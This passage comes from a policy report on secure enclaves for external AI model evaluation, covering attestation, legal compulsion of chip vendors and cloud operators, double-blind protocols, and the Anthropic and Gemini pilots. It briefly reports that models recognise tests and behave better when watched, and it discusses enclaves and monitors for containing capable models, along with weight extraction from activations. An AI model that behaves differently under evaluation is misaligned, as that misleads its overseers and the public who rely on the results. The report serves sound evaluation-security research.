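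Contracts offer limited protection. AWS's service terms include its restrictions on operator access, but its standard customer agreement excludes liability for the value of a customer's content. The agreement also generally caps total damages at what the customer paid for the service in question in the previous 12 months. A developer that had spent $100,000 on servers for an evaluation could recover at most that amount if someone stole the weights. The law may override these limits in some cases, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

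These incentives have less influence on a single employee offered a bribe. A thief could offer far more than the employee earns, and the employee would not bear most of the company's losses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves could also recruit anyone else with access to the key management system, including the developer's own employees.

Technical limits on each person's access are more useful against bribery. In Nitro's design, staff need short-lived credentials that work only on specified resources. AWS logs every administrative command and monitors the logs for suspicious patterns. Quotas limit how many servers one person can affect, and Redford and Kuan conclude that a malicious insider could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. That comparison makes sense for service interruptions, but it should not reassure an AI developer much, because a single server may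 hold a complete copy of the weights.

Technicians who handle the hardware need separate controls. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says the company strictly controls physical access to its data centres, but NCC Group did not assess those controls.

Nitro's restrictions therefore protect most against individual employees and least against AWS itself. When another company makes the chips, its signature makes it harder for the operator to cheat, but a single administrator might still carry out an attack such as Staleus. A developer who rents such servers should ask how many people must approve a change to the hypervisor on a single machine, and have an outside auditor check the answer.

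## Governments that can compel chip vendors and cloud operators

A government with authority over both a chip maker and a cloud operator can order them to act together against a customer, which they would otherwise have little reason to do. In the formula for theft by a cloud operator, *c* was the chance that the chip maker would help. A legal order could push *c* close to one, even if the company objects. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so an evaluation on their chips depends partly on US law and the US government's restraint, even if the developer, the evaluator and the server are all in other countries.

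### Four demands and what each would achieve

The most routine demand is for stored data. A cloud operator that receives an order for it can hand over the encrypted weights, the customer's billing details and a log of connections. The enclave protects the weights well against such an order if the developer runs its own key management system, but an operator that runs it for the developer may have to hand over the key too.

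An order for physical access to a server is more dangerous. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement or governments as one way an attacker could install their DDRop interposer. The operator also controls the host's software, so a government that compels only the operator could use the attack on an Intel TDX server to obtain the key to the weights without Intel knowing.

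The most powerful thing a government could demand is a vendor's signature. The vendor could keep its root key and certify one extra attestation key, which the government could use to forge reports. A second order could make the cloud operator supply the encrypted weights and divert the developer's connection. The vendor could also sign special firmware for a single server, and AMD's reports would not reveal the change if the firmware carried the standard version number.

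A vendor that must keep an order secret cannot use the usual remedies of warning its customers and openly revoking the extra key. Secrecy also makes the argument that vendors would never risk their reputations much weaker, because customers cannot leave over an order they never hear about.

A government that can order a developer to hand over its weights doesn't need to compel chip vendors or cloud operators to get them. Such compulsion is therefore mainly a problem for foreign developers, and for evaluators who want to keep their tests from another country's government.

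### What US law can require

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over stored data they control, wherever they keep it. In the act's findings, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2018), Congress complained that investigators had been unable to get such data when it was stored abroad. A US warrant can therefore reach the files of a European developer that rents a server in Frankfurt from an American cloud company.

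The act covers existing data and does not require a provider to write software or break encryption it has no key for. Selling processors is not a communications or cloud service, so the act is very unlikely to cover Intel's or AMD's signing keys.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) goes further because it can require active help. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. A company that receives a directive must provide the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection, and keep the collection secret.

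Congress let FISA Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Existing directives nevertheless stay in force until they expire, and the surveillance court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The heads of the US intelligence agencies and the Attorney General wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

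A dispute over data centres led Congress to widen the range of companies that section 702 covers. In 2022, the surveillance court sided with a company, whose name is secret, that had refused to take part. NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill* reports, citing sources, that the judges did not consider a data centre service a communications provider because it does not itself let users send or receive messages. In 2024, Congress added any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). The Senate intelligence committee described this as a technical change to close a critical gap that the litigation had exposed (Congressional Record, 2024).

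Critics think the change did much more than close the gap. The Brennan Center quotes a lawyer who had advised the surveillance court in that case as warning that scores of businesses without a specific exemption fall under the new definition. Goitein (2026) called the change a "radical expansion" in testimony to Congress and asked lawmakers to reverse it. Even the narrow reading is a problem for enclaves, because Congress apparently meant to cover companies such as data centre operators, which can open the servers.

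The section does not let the agencies target an American developer's communications, but they could target a foreign evaluator's. A British or French institute that sends questions about biological weapons to an American cloud could plausibly hold foreign intelligence information. It is less certain that the section covers a foreign developer's weights, because a court would have to treat a file of numbers in cloud storage as a communication.

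Whether section 702 reaches chip makers is disputed. Techzine's *Europe’s sovereign cloud has a blind spot* claims that the 2024 change explicitly covers hardware manufacturers and so lets the US secretly compel Intel and AMD to cooperate. The clause applies to a "service provider" with access to equipment and does not name hardware manufacturers. A chip maker normally loses access to a processor when it sells it. The government could argue that the vendor keeps some access through firmware updates, but the operator has to install those. The argument looks weak, though the surveillance court could accept it in a classified ruling.

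The section is much easier to apply to a cloud company that signs its own attestation reports. AWS is clearly a covered provider, and it also protects the signing keys for Nitro Enclaves. The government could describe a forged Nitro report as assistance with collecting a customer's communications. We don't know whether a court would agree, but AWS could not object that it is only a hardware manufacturer.

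If section 702 expires for good, the government will need an individual court order under Title I of the act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the place or facility under surveillance. This is a real safeguard for a private foreign company but a weak one for a government institute, because the act counts every part of a foreign government as a foreign power. Title I orders can also require technical assistance from a landlord, a custodian or any other person the order specifies, wording that could cover a chip vendor more easily than section 702 does.

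National security letters are much weaker, since the U.S. Code defines them as requests for reports, records or other information under a handful of statutes. The FBI can send one without a judge's approval and usually forbids the recipient from mentioning it. The FBI might use a letter to learn from a cloud company who rented a server and for how long, but it cannot use one to make the company sign firmware or open a machine.

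### When courts ordered keys and signed software

Two American cases show how far courts have been willing to go, although neither involved attestation. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple would have had to write and sign a version of its software that ran only on that phone and removed the limits on guessing the passcode. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work.

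The technical parallel with enclaves is close, because the phone accepted only software signed by Apple, just as a processor accepts only firmware signed by its vendor. The government wanted a version of the software for one device, and Apple refused. The FBI dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A judge in New York had already rejected a similar request in a drug case.

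In the other case, the FBI wanted information about one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. In 2013, a court ordered the company to hand over the private key that protected every customer's connection. The owner eventually complied and shut the service down. An appeals court upheld a contempt finding in 2014, mainly because Lavabit had not raised its objections properly in the lower court.

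A vendor's root key protects far more people than Lavabit's did, and Intel could afford a much longer legal fight. Still, the judge in the Lavabit case did not consider the key off limits merely because it also protected people the FBI was not investigating. The public knows about both disputes because the companies resisted and courts released the records. Orders under surveillance law normally stay secret, so a lack of public cases about attestation keys would be weak evidence that none exist.

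### Britain's notices and China's general duty

In Britain, a minister can issue a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The notice requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with future warrants, which can include removing encryption the operator applied. A senior judge has to approve the notice, and the recipient needs permission to reveal that it exists. The act defines operators broadly enough to include cloud companies and foreign firms with British users. It is doubtful that this definition covers a company that only supplies processors.

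Apple's dispute with the British government shows how such a notice might affect a product designed to prevent its own maker from reading users' data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection setting encrypts cloud backups with keys that only the user's devices hold. In February 2025, the press reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to data protected this way. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users that month and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August, the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand after pressure from Washington. But by October, newspapers were reporting a new notice limited to British users.

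Apple could respond to a government order by withdrawing a feature. A cloud operator could stop selling confidential virtual machines in Britain, and customers would at least notice. A chip vendor has fewer options because its processors are already in other companies' servers, which will accept anything the vendor signs.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep that work secret. The law does not list the kinds of company it covers or the kinds of help they must give, and it does not require a court order. Nothing in the article's wording excludes the signing keys of a Chinese chip maker such as Hygon. Chinese officials deny that the law forces companies to build backdoors, and some lawyers read the article as a general statement of duty.

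China also has a more specific rule that could help its government attack enclaves. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report newly discovered security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry may therefore learn about a flaw long before the vendor has a fix, and a cloud operator under state pressure could exploit it in the meantime.

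| Power | Whom it reaches | What it can require | Could it extend to signing keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Data they hold or control, in any country | Very unlikely |
| FISA section 702 (lapsed, with directives still in force) | Communications and cloud providers, and other service providers with access to equipment | Secret help with collecting foreigners' communications | Doubtful for chip makers; plausible for clouds that sign their own reports |
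| FISA Title I | Anyone the court's order specifies | Technical assistance against an individual target | Arguable |
| US national security letters | Communications providers and some financial companies | Records | No |
| UK technical capability notices | Telecommunications operators, including cloud companies and foreign firms | A lasting ability to help with warrants | Doubtful for chip makers; plausible for clouds that sign their own reports |
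| China's National Intelligence Law | All organisations and citizens | Support, assistance and cooperation | Yes, for Chinese vendors |

### Pressure without a court order

Governments can also influence vendors through money and export licences. In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives it no direct way to order Intel to sign anything. The same month, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for licences to export them. A company that depends on an official's goodwill for its largest sales may find an informal request harder to refuse than a court order, which it could appeal.

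Vendors also have a strong commercial reason to resist. Intel makes 76 per cent of its sales outside the US, and it warned American regulators that the government's involvement could hurt its foreign business, according to heise's *Intel-Chips*. If Intel were caught certifying a false key for an intelligence agency, it could lose much of that revenue, so a compelled signature is unlikely in an ordinary investigation. But a government might still consider the weights of a rival's best AI model worth the damage.

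On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts' claims that NVIDIA already had the technology to track chips and disable them remotely. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It argued that adding any would give hackers a weakness to exploit and would destroy trust in American technology.

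China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so it had its own reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. But outsiders could not inspect the GPU to rule out a backdoor, because most of its firmware is closed. Even if NVIDIA's denial is true, it might not reassure a Chinese customer, because a government could later order the company to sign firmware containing a backdoor, and the chip would accept it.

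The location checks that worried China are meant to stop smuggling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that US export controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs with false shipping papers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. In December 2025, NVIDIA confirmed that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay when it communicates with NVIDIA's servers. The software uses the GPU's confidential computing features.

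A developer could benefit from a location check, because ordinary attestation does not show which building a server is in. But the check would also send NVIDIA information about where its customers' machines are, and a US court could then order the company to hand over those records. If lawmakers combined location checks with remote disabling, the US government could also decide which foreign evaluations could run.

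On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models at short notice. The models returned on 1 July. An evaluator who had planned to test either model during those 19 days could have been unable to do so, even with a secure enclave. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the government's new controls on models as licensing in practice.

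Export controls could also stop an evaluation by preventing the chip vendor from supporting it, because GPU attestation relies on NVIDIA's online services and every vendor has to supply security updates. After the US restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones. A similar restriction on a foreign evaluator or cloud operator could leave its GPUs unable to pass attestation. The US could therefore decide whether another country's institute could test a model, although this would not expose any weights.

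### Testing a model across an allied border

Ansari notes that the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to insist. If the institute tests an American developer's model on American chips, the enclave adds little risk for the weights, because the US government can already compel the developer directly. The institute's tests are more exposed to the US government, but the two countries share a great deal of intelligence, and the US would gain little by secretly breaking into an ally's test of an American company.

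Allies also have ways to settle such disputes. US objections apparently led Britain to change its first demand to Apple, and exposure would embarrass either side. If the questions did leak, the institute could write new ones. For this kind of evaluation, relying on American vendors seems tolerable, provided the institute would be willing to show the same questions to the US government.

A European developer that puts its own weights on an American company's servers is in a worse position, because it cannot replace the weights after a leak and both the operator and the chip vendor are subject to a foreign government. Many European customers have the same concern about ordinary data, which has made "sovereign clouds" a political priority. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens'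 data without France's consent.

American cloud companies have responded with their own sovereign offerings, some of which use Intel's TDX. Heise advises customers to check who holds the decryption keys. Holding the keys helps against an order for stored data, but it does not help if someone can forge the attestation report that the customer's system checks before releasing a key.

France has gone furthest in trying to protect customers by law. Its SecNumCloud certificate has nearly 1,200 requirements, including rules on ownership and legal structure meant to protect a provider from non-European orders. In December 2025, S3NS, a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud, received the certificate for a service built on Google's technology. Techzine points out that the scheme does not certify the processor.

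ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts anyone with great power to coerce suppliers in the same category as the chip maker, and notes that the threat model for enclaves excludes such attackers. It concludes that confidential computing alone does not satisfy the section on foreign law in SecNumCloud, a scheme the agency runs. It advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or use their own guarded hardware instead. SC Media reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also questions whether enclaves can provide digital sovereignty.

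European experts disagree about how much the foreign processor matters. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architecture quoted by Techzine, focuses on the management processors inside Intel and AMD chips, which run below the operating system. Intel's can share the host's network address, so a firewall cannot tell their traffic apart. AMD's equivalent is the security co-processor that signs attestation reports. Goodacre believes states will find a way to use such components. Aurélien Francillon, a security researcher at the French institute EURECOM, compares a backdoor in a chip to a backdoor in a room inside a castle, which is useless to anyone who cannot get past the castle walls.

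Francillon's castle comparison works well for a server that a trusted European company runs on an isolated network. Even with firmware signed by Intel, an American agency would need someone to install it or carry the weights out. The comparison works less well for an enclave in a public cloud, because the operator already has physical access and may receive an order of its own. An attacker with a stolen or falsely certified attestation key could also get the key to the weights sent to a machine elsewhere, without needing access to the original server.

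Europe cannot quickly replace these chips. Francillon expects competitive data-centre processors based on RISC-V, an open design, to take decades. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, argues that every cloud provider, European or not, depends on components it does not fully control, so customers should decide which threats to protect against. A European developer could reasonably accept American processors in a data centre run by a company that only a European government can compel. The US would then need physical access or inside help as well as a vendor's signature.

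### Why the arrangement fails between rivals

A Chinese developer that let a Western institute test unreleased weights on American chips would be relying on the US government not to use its power over the chip vendor. The developer could insist on a data centre in China, but the institute would then have to worry about a Chinese operator with physical access and a duty to assist intelligence work. Switching to Hygon's processors would make the institute rely on the Chinese government's restraint instead, since that government could demand the vendor's signature as well as the operator's help. Export controls also limit which NVIDIA chips either side could legally use in China.

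Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for rival states to rely only on hardware vendors from one country. Under a treaty, the inspected party would also have physical access to the machines and possibly influence over the vendors. Commercial enclaves were not designed to resist an adversary with both. Designs that require approval from vendors in several countries might reduce the problem, but no such product is on the market.

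Most other countries could not host a neutral evaluation on their own equipment. Gomes cites estimates that the US has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. A third country that hosted an evaluation could guard the building and refuse foreign orders for physical access, but it would still have to import processors and firmware updates from companies it does not control.

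Ansari argues that hardware for international agreements should make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and inspections do for nuclear material, but does not have to be tamper-proof. That standard suits an agreement about how much computing a country may use, because a discovered violation can lead to sanctions or new inspections. It is a poor fit for evaluating secret weights, because the rival may already have a copy of the model by the time anyone finds a broken seal or a forged certificate.

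## How developers and evaluators who distrust each other share an enclave

Even if a developer and an evaluator both trust the chip vendor, the cloud operator and the governments behind them, they still have to protect themselves from each other. The enclave keeps the host out, but it does not stop the program inside from leaking one side's secrets to the other.

### What each side fears

The developer mainly fears the evaluator's code, which could hide pieces of the weights in its results. The code could also reveal the model's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers), which would help a competitor. Even the size of the weights file can be sensitive, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting.

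The evaluator fears that the tests will leak, that the developer will supply a different model from the one it sells, and that the developer's code will alter the answers. Tests can leak without bad intent, because routine logs of prompts can end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper by Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, states the conflict in terms of sets. Let *P*<sub>D</sub> be the information the developer wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information the evaluator needs. They have a privacy problem if these overlap:

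*P*<sub>D</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual if the evaluator's private information also overlaps with what the developer needs (*P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>D</sub> ≠ ∅). The developer has no real need to read the tests, but it does want to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The easiest way to find out is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the tests.

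Evaluators may need to hide their methods as well as their questions, so that developers can't game the tests. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and changed how their engines ran. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system being tested.

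Some developers promise certain customers that they will not keep any data, but an evaluator may be unable to check this. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because developers take part voluntarily. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written law could reverse this imbalance and force developers to expose their models to evaluators with poor security.

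Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to hiding the tests. The first is that secret tests escape public scrutiny, so nobody can tell whether they are any good. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators instead. The second is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators test them. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators deeper access to the model would provide many of the same benefits. This seems right for most tests, since a developer can explain how to get the best performance from a model without seeing the questions.

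### Why a cloud is easier to shut out than a partner

A customer who only wants to hide data from a cloud operator chooses all the software in the enclave and already trusts it. Attestation confirms that this software is running. When two customers share an enclave, each also has to trust what the software will do for the other.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the simplest case with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires write a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both read the program, check the enclave's measurement and send in their balances. The method works because the program contains no secrets.

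In an AI evaluation, both sides may want to keep their code secret. The developer's code for running the model can reveal the model's architecture, and the evaluator's code for scoring answers can reveal the evaluation method. But if each side hides its code, neither can confirm that the other's is safe.

Trask and colleagues propose that each side may hide part of its code if a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden part uses only operations on a list both sides have agreed on. These operations cannot send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere that would send it out. The proposal relies on secret code being made of ordinary parts. For example, a confidential neural network design is a sequence of standard operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays, from public libraries like PyTorch.

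This rule stops hidden code from opening a connection and sending the tests to the developer, but hidden code can still leak information through the results it is supposed to return. If the developer receives any output, even an average score, its hidden code could encode part of a test question in that output. The evaluator's hidden code could similarly pack weights into a list of results using only permitted arithmetic. A list of safe operations cannot rule this out, because each operation would be harmless on its own.

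The size of the output limits how much data the evaluator's code can steal. Suppose the evaluator receives 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and each token can carry about 16 bits. The answers could carry at most about one megabyte of stolen data, which is 1/500,000 of a model with 500 gigabytes of weights. But a 32-byte decryption key would easily fit, so the program has to keep any such key out of reach of the evaluator's code.

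The list of permitted operations also does not prevent the developer from deceiving the evaluator. These operations are enough to build any neural network, so the developer's hidden code could run a different model from the one promised, or return a refusal whenever a question looks dangerous.

### The double-blind protocol

The protocol that Trask and colleagues describe runs on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets people run code on data they cannot see. The developer first gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the questions and the scoring code. One of them rents the enclave and starts it with an operating system that has no keyboard, screen or remote login. Both then request an attestation report and check it themselves.

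The developer's and evaluator's programs have to work together, even though neither side can see the other's code. Each side can publish a mock, which is a fake model or fake set of questions in the same format as the real one. The evaluator writes and debugs its code using the fake model before any secret is involved. If the model uses a standard interface, the developer can name that interface instead of publishing a mock.

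Both sides then upload their real code, with any secret parts blacked out, along with the weights and the tests. Each receives the other's visible code and the confirmation from syft-restrict, and approves or rejects the job. PySyft runs nothing until both have approved. It then runs the job and sends the result to the party or parties they chose beforehand, after which the enclave is shut down.

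In this order, the weights and the tests reach the enclave before the parties have approved each other's code, so both parties rely on PySyft to keep them safe until then. An earlier pilot moved them only after approval, which seems safer because a party that rejects the code has not handed over anything.

### A rehearsal with five questions

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier pilot between Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. It was a rehearsal, with GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret model and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret tests. Each organisation stored its files on its own servers, and the computation ran on a rented machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud with AMD's SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100.

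A researcher at either organisation could write an evaluation using the mocks and submit it with rules on its inputs, how it would run and who would receive the output. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and the rules, and a shared log recorded every action. The enclave then fetched the real files over an encrypted connection, ran the model, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

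The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving a job with five questions. A real evaluation would have more code to review, and the reviewers might not all be available at once.

The rehearsal tested cooperation more than security. It did not hide the model's architecture from the evaluator, and the parties used Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services to check attestation. Participants said they saw too much technical detail and wanted something like the padlock browsers show for secure websites. A simple symbol would save time but hide the assumptions the parties most need to discuss. OpenMined acknowledges that the rehearsal did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

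### The Gemini pilot

The pilot that Google announced in August 2026 used real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reserved prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

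The AILuminate test ran on one Google Cloud server with Intel TDX and a single H100. Google's software streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined, Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
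| Tests | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased AILuminate prompts; a private Singaporean set |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP and an H100 | Intel TDX and an H100 |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google, also the developer |
| Who checked attestation | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services | Google's services |
| Code the other side could not inspect | None of the evaluation code | Part of Google's code for running the model |
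| Measurements in the technical report | Time taken | No scores or timings |

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot. They say the main obstacle is the human work of legal agreements and code review, as it was in 2024.

Flash-Lite ran on one GPU and was the smallest and cheapest model in a family released in 2025, so Google's description of it as "frontier class" is generous. The largest models need many GPUs, often across several servers, and Trask and colleagues leave that setup for future work.

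They also speculate that enclaves could help contain highly capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But a hash taken at launch does not reflect later changes, so a separate monitor would have to detect them and stop the machine.

### What the parties still took on trust

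Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. One is that Google could not easily rebuild Flash-Lite from operations in public libraries, so some proprietary code remained that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the permitted list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The pilot therefore lacked one of the protocol's main safeguards, and AVERI relied on Google's word that the hidden code did not leak prompts or alter answers.

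The second weakness is that AVERI relied on Google to connect the measurement of the enclave's operating system to the public source code. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build also uses private signing keys, so an evaluator cannot compile the source and obtain the same measurement.

The third weakness is Google's role in attestation. The evaluators could have reduced that role by checking Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures themselves, but this would not have solved the problem with the build.

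The security company CENSUS tested the same type of Google server, with TDX and H100 GPUs, and found that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* also reports security shortcomings that still need attention. But testing the platform cannot show what Google's hidden code did in the pilot.

Google relied less on trust because its weights stayed in its own cloud and the evaluators received text. It had to rely on PySyft to run only the approved code, but the software's lead author, Andrew Trask, works at both OpenMined and Google. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of whether a developer would send valuable weights to a cloud it does not control.

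MLCommons had to trust AVERI with its unreleased prompts. Anyone who relies on the scores also has to trust AVERI's staff, because the staff judged the answers themselves. The enclave can help show how the answers were produced, but not whether the staff judged them fairly.

Google supplied the hidden code, the operating system, the verification and the building, so the pilot falls short of Isaac and colleagues' claim that the arrangement lets the parties verify cryptographically that both secrets stay private. It still improved on a promise not to keep logs. Prompts could no longer slip into Google's training data through routine logging, and someone at Google would have had to plan a leak. This is probably enough for a benchmark owner who mainly worries about accidents, but a government with secret questions about weapons should ask for stronger protection.

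### Letting evaluators see inside the model

Both pilots let evaluators read a model's answers, but answers are becoming less reliable evidence because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Their written reasoning does not always show this recognition. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that external evaluators need access to the model's internals to counter this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible for such audits and what is in use.

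Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave for this kind of work. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four things an evaluator could do in it:

- record activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text
- change those numbers to see how the model's behaviour shifts
- see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each piece of text
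- measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

The evaluator would make these requests through a fixed interface and never receive the weights. A second layer would check and limit everything that leaves the enclave.

Without such limits, activations can give the weights away. Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

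*y* = *W* *x*

If *x* contains *d* numbers, an evaluator can record the exact values of *x* and *y* for *d* sufficiently different inputs, arrange them as the columns of two matrices, *X* and *Y*, and calculate *W* = *Y* *X*<sup>−1</sup>. For a layer that takes 10,000 numbers, 10,000 recordings could be enough, and a single long document might supply them. Repeating this for every step would recover most of the model.

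Even the scores a model gives to each possible next token reveal a detail of its architecture. The model computes these scores, perhaps 100,000 of them, from a much shorter list of *d* internal numbers. However many sets of scores an evaluator collects, they vary in only about *d* independent directions, so counting the directions reveals *d*. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could manage the risk of sharing the scores, which make tests much more precise. An agreement is less suitable for activations, because a breach could expose the weights themselves.

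The interface therefore has to return less than the evaluator might like. It could round the numbers, cap how many leave the enclave, or run the analysis inside and release only the conclusion. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises a test might need only one number per prompt, which is far safer to release than thousands of raw activations.

Pour Demain tested the speed of such a system by running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight H200 GPUs on Tinfoil's platform. The test used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations. Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent in normal use and by 33.4 per cent with the tool attached.

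Copying the activations caused little of the extra delay. Normally, the processor records the hundreds of instructions a GPU needs for each token and replays them with a single command. The tool cannot copy activations during a replay, so it turns replay off, and the processor has to send each instruction separately over the encrypted connection. In another series of runs, turning off replay without using the tool caused a 33.1 per cent slowdown, compared with 38.3 per cent with the tool.

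These percentages compare confidential mode with the same software outside it, so they leave out a larger slowdown from the tool itself. In the second series, a run outside confidential mode took 0.445 seconds without the tool and 1.567 seconds with it. A run with both the tool and confidential mode took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as a run with neither. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better version of the tool could keep the shortcut for the layers an evaluator is not studying.

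The test shows that deep access to a very large model inside an enclave is practical, but not that the limits on output would stop a determined evaluator from extracting weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which describes what appears to be the same design, says the underlying enclave technology is ready for production but the evaluation layer still needs to be built and tested. A useful next step would be to have researchers try to steal the weights of a public model through the interface, which would harm nobody if they succeeded.

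### Whether customers get the model that passed

Even a well-run evaluation can mislead the public if the developer then sells a different model from the one tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to do this, because changes that make a model more useful to customers may make it do worse in a safety test. A developer could also release the wrong version by mistake, since companies keep many versions of each model.

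The enclave alone does not prevent a developer from submitting one model for testing and serving another to customers. A signed report with a hash of the weights identifies the file that the enclave tested, but not the file loaded on the servers that customers use. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the Gemini pilot matched those behind Google's public service.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary label that reveals nothing about its design. Labels would help honest developers avoid confusion, but a dishonest developer could put the same label on two models. An evaluator could also send identical prompts to the tested model and the public service and compare the answers. Large differences would be suspicious, but similar answers would be weaker evidence that the models match, because two versions can agree on ordinary prompts and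 differ on dangerous ones. The evaluator cannot use its secret prompts for this comparison, because sending them to the public service would expose them.

Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues, offers a stronger method that uses one enclave to test the model and another to serve it. The auditor shares its code and tests only with a regulator. The developer and the auditor check the test enclave's attestation, then send the enclave the encrypted model and tests. The enclave runs the auditor's code in a sandbox, which keeps the code from interfering with the rest of the software, and releases one overall score. It then signs a record that links the score to hashes of the model, the audit code and the tests, and publishes it in a public log.

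When the developer later offers the model to customers, the second enclave fetches this record from the log. It hashes the weights the developer loads and refuses to run if the hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. Customers can keep these statements as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to prove in court which model was driving.

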